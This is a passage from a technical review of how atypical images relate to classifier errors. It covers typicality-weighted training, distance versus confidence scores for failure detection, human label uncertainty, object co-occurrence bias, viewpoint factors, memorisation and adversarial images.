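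The error rate also rose by 10 to 13 points between the validation images and the new typical ones, which shows how much the source of the photographs can matter. The atypical images came from a third collection, so typicality may not account for the whole difference. Because they were also chosen for being strange, the result is strong evidence about extreme cases, such as a car that hardly looks like a car, but weaker evidence about the gradual decline from a plain mug to a square one.

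Saleh and colleagues didn't match the images for confidence either, though they show atypical images that a network misclassified with 100% confidence. A direct test would add human typicality ratings of held-out photographs to the regression above, alongside confidence and the network's atypicality score. That would show whether the human ratings predict errors that the other two measures don't.

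### Typicality during training

Saleh and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors by weighting the training images differently. They argued that ordinary training emphasises images near the boundary between categories, and that an image can be atypical without being near a boundary. They estimated the typicality of the training images with a separate program that used hand-designed visual features, so they used human judgement only for the test images.

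They retrained AlexNet's last layer on 16,153 ImageNet pictures of the six categories. Accuracy after ten passes through the data, in percent, was:

| Training images that counted more | Atypical test images | Typical test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 83.5 |
| Random ones | 66.5 | 83.8 |
| Typical ones | 68.6 | 79.9 |
| Atypical ones | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| Very typical and very atypical ones | 71.5 | 83.5 |

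Emphasising both extremes worked best on atypical images, with almost no loss of accuracy on typical ones. In a second experiment, with 4,950 pictures from another collection, it again did best on atypical images, raising accuracy on them from 48.4% to 56.4%. But opposite weightings both helped in the first experiment, so it is hard to say why any of them worked. The paper reports no repeated runs, so small differences between the rows mean little.

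*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) uses typicality to make a classifier's confidence scores more trustworthy. Its premise is that some training images fit their labels badly, such as an image labelled "horse" that shows a human body with a horse's head. Training pushes the network towards full confidence in such labels, which may teach it to be overconfident on similar images later.

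The method separates the direction of the list of logits from its length. During training, it multiplies the direction by a number T between 10 and 100, with low values for typical images and high values for atypical ones. Suppose there are two categories, and the correct one's value in the direction is 0.1 higher than the other's. With T at 10, the log-odds are 1 and the probability of the correct category is 73%, so the image still has a large effect on training. With T at 100, the log-odds are 10 and the probability is over 99.99%, so the image has little effect.

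On ImageNet, the typicality-based method raised ResNet-50's error-detection AUROC from 0.862 to 0.871, with accuracy almost unchanged (76.4% against 76.1%). On CIFAR-100, it raised ResNet-110's AUROC from 0.841 to 0.854, but a method that doesn't use typicality reached 0.872, partly because it also made the network more accurate. The typicality-based method did better than the other when the test also included images from outside the network's categories.

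These gains are only indirect evidence about typicality gradients. The method describes each image by two numbers, the mean and variance of its features, and compares them with those of earlier images from any category. Replacing this measure with nearest-neighbour distance or a mixture of Gaussians brought no improvement. The method computes typicality only during training.

### Distance against confidence

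In most comparisons, distance scores have not beaten confidence at predicting errors. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites an earlier evaluation in which confidence remained the best score across a wide range of datasets and networks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence* (2026) notes that elaborate alternatives rarely beat confidence and related scores, and that distance scores such as Mahalanobis are meant more for detecting foreign inputs than misclassified ones.

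The result also holds outside image classification. For a model that identifies molecules from mass spectra, *When should we trust the annotation* (2026) reports an error measure of 0.886 for the best distance score and 0.30 for confidence, where lower is better.

Gogulapati tested both parts of the prediction on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 92.9% accuracy. The typicality score was each image's distance from the mean of its predicted category, with all features put on the same scale. Misclassified images were further from that mean on average than correctly classified ones (0.714 against 0.558), which supports the first part. But the classifier's confidence ranked the errors much better than distance did, and adding distance to confidence made the ranking worse.

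| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 |

Entropy here measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the categories, and it ranks images almost exactly as confidence does.

It is surprising that adding the distance score did harm, since a formula could give it no weight. Gogulapati suggests that the way of combining the scores is part of the cause. Confidence is just below 100% for most images, so even a modest contribution from distance can reorder them. The regression data also included only 76 errors. Using the log-odds of confidence, as in the regression above, would spread out the crowded confidence values. The experiment used one network, one training run and a simple distance, so it is better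 evidence against that particular combination than against typicality in general.

Shin and Kim offer a more general explanation for such failures, which is that distances in activation space mostly measure how well an image is separated from other categories, and confidence already contains that information. On ViT-B/16, measuring distance within the predicted category instead of across the whole training set raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone. When they combined it with confidence, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points.

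Distance did help when they combined it with confidence. They used the nearest-neighbour distance described earlier, with the leading directions removed, and converted both measures to percentiles, which avoids the crowding in Gogulapati's experiment. They then combined the percentiles using a single weight chosen on ordinary validation images.

The combined score matched or beat confidence on AUROC in 379 of 385 comparisons on images that differed from the training data, and its largest loss was 0.0002. The gains were greatest on natural collections such as ImageNet-A, and on networks whose confidence ranked errors poorly. Of two versions of ViT-B/16, the one whose confidence ranked errors less well gained 0.42 percentage points and the other gained 0.08. A researcher can therefore use ordinary validation images to estimate whether typicality is likely to be worth adding. The benefit will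 probably be very small if the network's confidence already ranks errors well.

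## Borderline objects, unusual settings and other cases that need separate tests

An image can be atypical for several reasons, and each needs its own test. A mug shaped like a pig is a poor example of a mug, while a wide cup with a tiny handle might be either a mug or a bowl. A plain mug is a good example, but it can be photographed in an unusual place, such as on the roof of a car, or from an unusual angle, such as from below. All four images could get a high atypicality score, so the score alone wouldn't identify the reason.

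### Borderline inputs

People disagree about borderline inputs too, as McCloskey and Glucksberg found with items such as bookends. If 26 of 51 people call a blurry picture a cat and 25 call it a dog, we learn little about the network by counting "dog" as an error. One solution is to count errors only on images where, say, 90% of people agree, and for the rest to compare the network's probabilities with people's votes.

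Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, trained networks on the split of human votes for each picture, using the CIFAR-10H labels described earlier, with about 50 votes per picture. If 70% of people say "cat" and 30% say "dog", the training penalty is 0.7 times the usual penalty for "cat" plus 0.3 times the usual penalty for "dog". It is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and rises to 1.39 if the network gives 0.99 and 0.01. With the single label "cat", the penalty would keep falling as the probability of "cat" approached 1.

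The votes cover only the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so Peterson and colleagues trained on those and tested on the 50,000 images that researchers normally train on. Averaged over eight kinds of convolutional network, accuracy rose from 83.5% with single labels to 84.5% with human votes. On a collection of less typical animals, such as zebras for "horse" and gazelles for "deer", it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%.

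The probabilities improved more than the accuracy. On the zebras and gazelles, the average penalty fell from 2.9 to 1.8, so the geometric mean probability of the correct category rose from about 6% to 17%. The networks also became much less confident in their wrong answers, but only slightly less confident in their right ones.

Any softening of the labels might have this effect, so Peterson and colleagues compared several kinds. They further trained networks already trained on CIFAR-10, using different labels. The results for VGG show the average penalty on held-out images, measured against both the human votes and the ordinary single labels.

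| Labels in further training | Against human votes | Against single labels |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Single labels | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Blends of two pictures and their labels | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| One softened label per category | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human votes for each picture | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Training on people's votes for each picture brought the networks' uncertainty closest to people's, so it matters which pictures people are unsure about. This training gave no advantage when the test used single labels, and a test that ignores human uncertainty can miss the improvement.

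### Human and model uncertainty

The uncertainty of networks trained in the usual way follows human uncertainty only weakly. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared the uncertainty of eight networks with the disagreement among human votes in CIFAR-10H and in FER+, a collection of small photographs of faces. Up to ten people labelled each face in FER+, each choosing one of eight emotions. The rank correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+.

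On 50.4% of CIFAR-10H images, people disagreed but all eight networks gave the same answer. Singh and Pakrashi call these a critical failure case, because agreement among the networks hides the ambiguity. However, they counted people as disagreeing if even one of about 51 gave a different answer. If each person made a careless mistake 1% of the time, 40% of clear pictures would count as ambiguous. The networks' shared answer was wrong on only 8 of those 5,044 images, so many of the images were probably not ambiguous in any useful sense.

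FER+ gives better evidence because emotions are harder to judge and fewer raters means fewer stray votes. Among images on which people disagreed, most of the networks chose the wrong emotion for 8.6% when the networks all agreed and 36% when they disagreed. Disagreement among networks is therefore a useful warning of errors, even though the networks agree on many images that people find ambiguous.

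Good classifiers may make most of their remaining errors on ambiguous images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that as CIFAR-10 classifiers improved, the images they still got wrong were increasingly ones that people were unsure about. This fits Singh and Pakrashi's results, because a network can classify most ambiguous images correctly and still make most of its errors on them, if it makes few errors on other images. As networks become more accurate, their measured error rates also depend more on how researchers treat disputed labels.

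Vision-language models' uncertainty also correlates only weakly with people's. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), 13 models judged whether a picture supports a statement, and the median correlation between their uncertainty and people's was 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the equivalent text-only task. A common way to measure such a model's uncertainty is to sample several answers and see how much they vary. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that this method underestimates uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, because an overconfident representation of the picture makes the answers too similar.

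The natural score for a borderline input is the gap between its top two categories, such as the log-odds in the four-point example, which were 0.8 for the borderline picture and 8 for the odd one. A small gap corresponds to the low-confidence half of Yuksekgonul and colleagues' quadrants. The gap tracks human doubt only weakly, so a researcher should also collect people's votes on a sample of images. Distances to category means may also help, because Battleday and colleagues' models beat the network's own probabilities by the most on pictures that people disagreed about.

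### Agreement as a definition of typicality

Some researchers define typical images as those people agree on, which makes ambiguity and atypicality the same thing. Anderson, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Category systems for real-world scenes*, had 20 people sort 720 outdoor photographs into six kinds of place, such as farm, beach and car park. Other participants sorted them by spatial layout, or by colour and general appearance. For each category, the researchers classed the 30 images with the most agreement as typical and the 30 with the least agreement as atypical.

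Anderson and colleagues predicted an image's category in one system from its categories in the other two, for example the kind of place from its layout and appearance. In every combination, predictions were more accurate for typical images. They conclude that the systems are most closely related for typical examples.

Part of this advantage follows from defining the correct answer as the most popular label. If only half of the people chose "farm", another person would match that answer only about half the time. A classifier could do worse on such images simply because their labels are less certain.

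Poor photographs also lower agreement. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its tiny pictures, 32 pixels on each side, produce varied answers.

Collecting typicality ratings and label votes separately lets researchers distinguish the effect of typicality from that of ambiguity. If the error rate still rises as typicality falls among images with nearly unanimous labels, ambiguity can't be the main explanation. If the rise disappears, the apparent typicality effect came mostly from borderline inputs.

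### Ordinary objects in unusual settings

In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied objects that appear without their usual neighbours. They call a model's reliance on those neighbours "typicality bias", but the term describes how typical the scene is, and a toaster next to a giraffe can still be a highly typical toaster.

They measured how typical a pair of objects is by how often the two appear in the same picture. For objects i and j, the score is

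NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −log p(i, j),

where p(i, j) is the share of pictures containing both objects, and p(i) and p(j) are the shares containing each one. NPMI stands for normalised pointwise mutual information. It is 1 if the two always appear together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never appear together.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures, with toasters in 20, microwaves in 50 and cars in 200. Ten pictures contain both a toaster and a microwave, ten times the one expected by chance, so that pair scores log 10 / −log 0.01, or 0.5. One picture contains both a toaster and a car, where chance would give four, so that pair scores −0.2. Just counting the pictures that two objects share would make common objects such as people look like typical neighbours of everything.

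Gairola and colleagues calculated these scores for 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each kind, they compared held-out pictures showing it with the most typical fifth of its partners to those showing it with the least typical fifth, leaving out pictures that contained partners from both groups. They tested models from five families, including object detectors, image classifiers and vision-language models.

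All five families did worse with atypical partners, by 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Accuracy was measured differently across the families, so their gaps aren't directly comparable. Part of the gap also depends on which dataset defines the typical pairs. Dividing the same COCO pictures using pair statistics from another dataset, Objects365, shrank the gaps by 0.5 to 3.9 points but didn't eliminate them.

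Another weakness of testing with natural photographs is that those with strange combinations of objects may be harder in other ways, such as being more cluttered. Gairola and colleagues therefore built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 computer-generated scenes. Each shows a target object with up to five other objects, either all typical or all atypical companions for it. Some scenes contain only objects that never appear together in COCO's training pictures.

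As the number of objects accompanying the target rose from zero to four, the score of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, fine-tuned here on COCO, fell from 91.3 to 88.6 on typical scenes and from 92.0 to 48.0 on atypical ones. Poor image quality is an unlikely explanation, because people had little trouble with an earlier version of the scenes. They named the target in 98.3% of scenes where it had no accompanying objects and 97.3% of those where the accompanying objects never appear with it in COCO. For DINOv3, the figures were 98.0% and 67.0%.

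The gap grew with larger training sets and shrank with larger networks. Among networks of the same size, it was 10.8 points for CLIP, which trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and 14.7 for OpenCLIP, which trained on two billion. It also grew across three generations of DINO, from 19.3 to 21.5 to 23.9, although these differ in more than the amount of data. With the data held fixed, the gap fell as network size increased, from 16.5 to 11.0 for OpenCLIP and from 28.1 to 19.8 for DINOv3. There is therefore no good reason to expect scale alone to remove the problem.

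### What changing the training pictures shows

If a network relies on usual neighbours because its training pictures contain them, then changing the neighbours should reduce the gap. Gairola and colleagues tested this by pasting extra objects into training pictures, with a preference for atypical partners. The probability of choosing an object was proportional to

exp(3.5 × (1 − NPMI) / 2).

In the example above, an object that never appears with toasters would be about 14 times as likely as a microwave to be pasted beside one. The researchers used this rule late in training, together with some generated scenes.

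The table shows the gap between typical and atypical settings for the fine-tuned DINOv3, in percentage points.

| Training | COCO photographs | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| Pasting real objects | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Pasting real and generated objects | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| The same, preferring atypical partners | 3.9 | −0.8 |

The full method reduced the gap by 1.6 points on photographs and 23.0 on synthetic scenes. But ordinary pasting of real and generated objects reduced it by nearly as much, 1.4 and 22.9 points, and pasting only real objects reduced the gap on photographs by 1.8 points, slightly more than the full method. When the researchers repeated the training four times, the gap on photographs averaged 4.1 with the preference for atypical partners and 4.2 without it. But the preference slightly raised scores on scenes whose objects never appear together in COCO,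 from 95.1 to 96.1.

These results support the idea that the combinations of objects in training help cause the gap. They give much less support to the idea that the added objects need to be especially atypical. Pasting in a random object usually creates an odd combination anyway.

Another experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Gairola and colleagues took training pictures that contained exactly two kinds of object, removed the second object and filled in the hole. This reduced the synthetic gap only from 20.0 to 18.2 points and widened the gap on photographs from 4.8 to 5.2. A network seems to need training pictures that show objects with varied neighbours, and pictures of an object alone are a poor substitute.

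Pasting also gives the network more objects to learn from, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new combinations. A cleaner test would paste the same objects equally often in two conditions, with typical partners in one and atypical partners in the other.

The improvement on synthetic scenes also transferred poorly to new photographs. On Objects365 images, using that dataset's own pair statistics, DINOv3's gap was 7.9 points after standard training and 7.7 with the full method. Pasted pictures and synthetic scenes both combine objects artificially, which may be why training on one helped so much with the other.

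A researcher can test the effect of setting by changing the background while keeping the object the same. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) did this with 35 networks and found that recognition declined steadily as the background became less related to the object. Accuracy was about the same on black, white and random-noise backgrounds, so the choice among these should matter little. If replacing the background of a mug photo sharply lowers its atypicality score, the setting probably caused the high score.

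### Unusual viewpoints and renditions

A researcher needs images labeled for factors such as pose, lighting and style to separate the effect of a camera angle or drawing style from that of the object itself.

For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), annotators compared each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three "prototypical" images of the same category and marked which of 16 factors made it different. The researchers then chose one main factor for each image. The prototypical images were the ones that ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest confidence, so people might not consider them the best examples of their category.

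For each factor, they calculated an error ratio:

error rate on images with that factor / error rate on all images.

One vision transformer misclassified 16% of images overall, but about a third of those marked for texture, occlusion (something blocking the object) or subcategory. The error rates for these three factors were between 2.02 and 2.11 times the overall rate, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the factor makes no difference. Subcategory, which marks an unusual breed or type within the category, is the factor closest to Rosch's idea of an atypical member.

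The same three factors were most closely associated with errors across 2,200 models. Images that differed mainly in pose were relatively easy. But ImageNet's original labels were also least accurate for the factors on which models did worst, so some apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

Pose may have seemed harmless because few ImageNet photographs show objects from very unusual angles. ObjectNet is a harder test. According to *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), it controls viewpoint, rotation and background, and about 18,500 of its images belong to 113 categories that match ImageNet's.

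The table gives accuracy in percent, as reported in *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced the network of that name. The researchers trained a linear classifier on ImageNet using each network's activations and tested it on several collections.

| Network | ImageNet validation | ObjectNet | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 66.4 | 81.1 | 65.4 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 79.0 | 91.1 | 71.3 |
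| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 78.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 80.2 | 92.2 | 71.9 |

DINOv3 was only about one point more accurate than DINOv2 on ImageNet, but almost 13 points more accurate on ObjectNet. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a network handles unusual views. The three newest networks still scored 9 to 11 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, though the two tests cover different categories. These networks did much better on artistic renditions than on sketches, so "rendition" is too broad to treat as one factor.

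ObjectNet changes viewpoint, rotation and background together, so its average score doesn't show which one causes an error. A researcher can isolate the effect of viewpoint by photographing the same mug from measured angles against the same background. Computer-generated scenes make this easier, and *MAPS* (2026) tests 20 ImageNet networks with controlled three-dimensional scenes. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) used a different task, outlining real objects seen from many views, and found that changes of viewpoint affected every network tested, including DINOv3.

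People also find objects harder to recognize from odd angles, but they can compensate if they have time. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka and Abbas, 2024) found that people did better than most networks and vision-language models of the time, though Gemini 1.5 was an exception. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their performance fell to the level of the networks. Studies that collect human ratings of such photographs should therefore fix the viewing time.

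Confidence still partly predicts errors on ObjectNet. Shin and Kim report that it separates correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82 for five ImageNet networks. The highest logit, which is the "raw typicality" of the predicted category in Lake and colleagues' terms, did worse for all five, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80.

### Rare images that networks classify correctly

The prototype prediction is that images far from their class mean should be more likely to cause errors. One exception is a rare image that resembles a rare training image. A network may correctly classify a pig-shaped mug because it has memorised another one from its training set, even though both are far from the average mug.

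Vitaly Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that memorising rare training examples can be necessary for high accuracy. Many categories have a long tail of rare kinds, each with perhaps one or two training examples. A network that ignored those examples as noise would misclassify similar images later.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained many networks on random parts of a training set and compared those that had trained on a particular image with those that hadn't. For example, if 90% of networks trained on a photo of a certain pig-shaped mug recognised a second one, but only 30% of the others did, the first photo's influence on the second would be 60 percentage points. They found test images whose correct classification depended heavily on a single training image, often one that looked very similar.

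Distance to individual exemplars handles these cases better than distance to the class mean. In the four-point example, the odd picture is at (2, 4). If category A had a fifth training image at (2, 3.8), the class mean would move to (2, 0.76). The odd picture would be 3.24 from the mean but only 0.2 from its nearest training image. Its distance from the mean would suggest a likely error, even though the nearby training image suggests that the answer is well supported.

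To test whether memorising training images helps a classifier, a researcher can take held-out images that are about equally far from their class mean and split them by distance to the nearest training image with the same label. If memorising helps, the error rate should be lower for the images with a close neighbour. The researcher should also check the training labels, because a network that has memorised a wrong label can confidently repeat the mistake.

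### Typical-looking images that networks get wrong

The prediction that classifiers make more errors on atypical inputs also fails for adversarial images, which look ordinary to people but contain small changes designed to make a network fail. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the network's probability for a wrong category while keeping every change within a small limit.

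Small changes to a picture can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each from 0 to 255. Suppose a simple classifier gave each number a weight of either 0.0001 or −0.0001. Changing every number by 2 in the direction that favours the wrong category would raise that category's logit by about 30. Deep networks aren't this simple, but small changes can add up in a similar way.

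Small image changes that mislead a network can also influence people a little. Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two slightly altered versions of the same picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the version the network favoured a few percentage points more often than chance, even when the picture showed something else. The effect was far too small to make anyone mistake the object under normal conditions, so human typicality ratings would be almost no help in predicting the network's error.

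A typicality score computed from the network's activations may fail to detect an adversarial image. If the attack moves a picture of a bear to the middle of the "truck" activations in one layer, any score based on that layer will be that of a typical truck. Some attacks may leave the picture in an unusual part of the activation space, where a distance score could detect it, but an attacker who knows the score can search for changes that keep the distance low. The test should therefore include attacks designed against both the score and the classifier. Checking the answer with a second network may also miss errors, since adversarial images often fool networks other than the one they were made for.

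Peterson and colleagues found that training on human votes made networks more resistant to adversarial changes, although the training was not designed to do so.

Misleading cues can cause similar errors without an attacker. *How Far Is Too Far?* also tested networks on images with the object removed and only the background left, and all 35 networks picked the missing object's category more often than chance. A network that relies on such cues could label an ordinary mug a toaster because it is on a kitchen counter. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues mention a more serious case, in which COVID-19 detection systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed in new hospitals.

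A typicality score can make errors caused by background cues harder to notice, because a cue that was common in a category's training images makes a new image look more typical of that category. Researchers can check for this by removing the object and classifying the background alone. If the network gives the same answer, that answer may not depend on the object.

The table matches each kind of input to the score that should detect it.

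| Kind of input | Score that should detect it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical member, such as a pig-shaped mug | Distance to the class mean, ranked within the category | Also rises for odd settings and viewpoints |
| Borderline input | Gap between the two best categories | Follows human disagreement only weakly |
| Ordinary object in an unusual setting | NPMI with neighbouring objects, or the change in distance when the background is replaced | Needs labels for the other objects or an edited picture |
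| Unusual viewpoint or rendition | Error ratio for the labelled factor | Applies to groups of images, not to a single new one |
| Rare image similar to a training image | Distance to the nearest training images with the predicted label | Misleading if those labels are wrong |
| Adversarial image | No dependable typicality score; test with deliberate attacks | An attacker can also target the detector |
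| Typical object with a misleading cue | Confidence in the same answer when the object is removed | The background can also suggest the correct answer |
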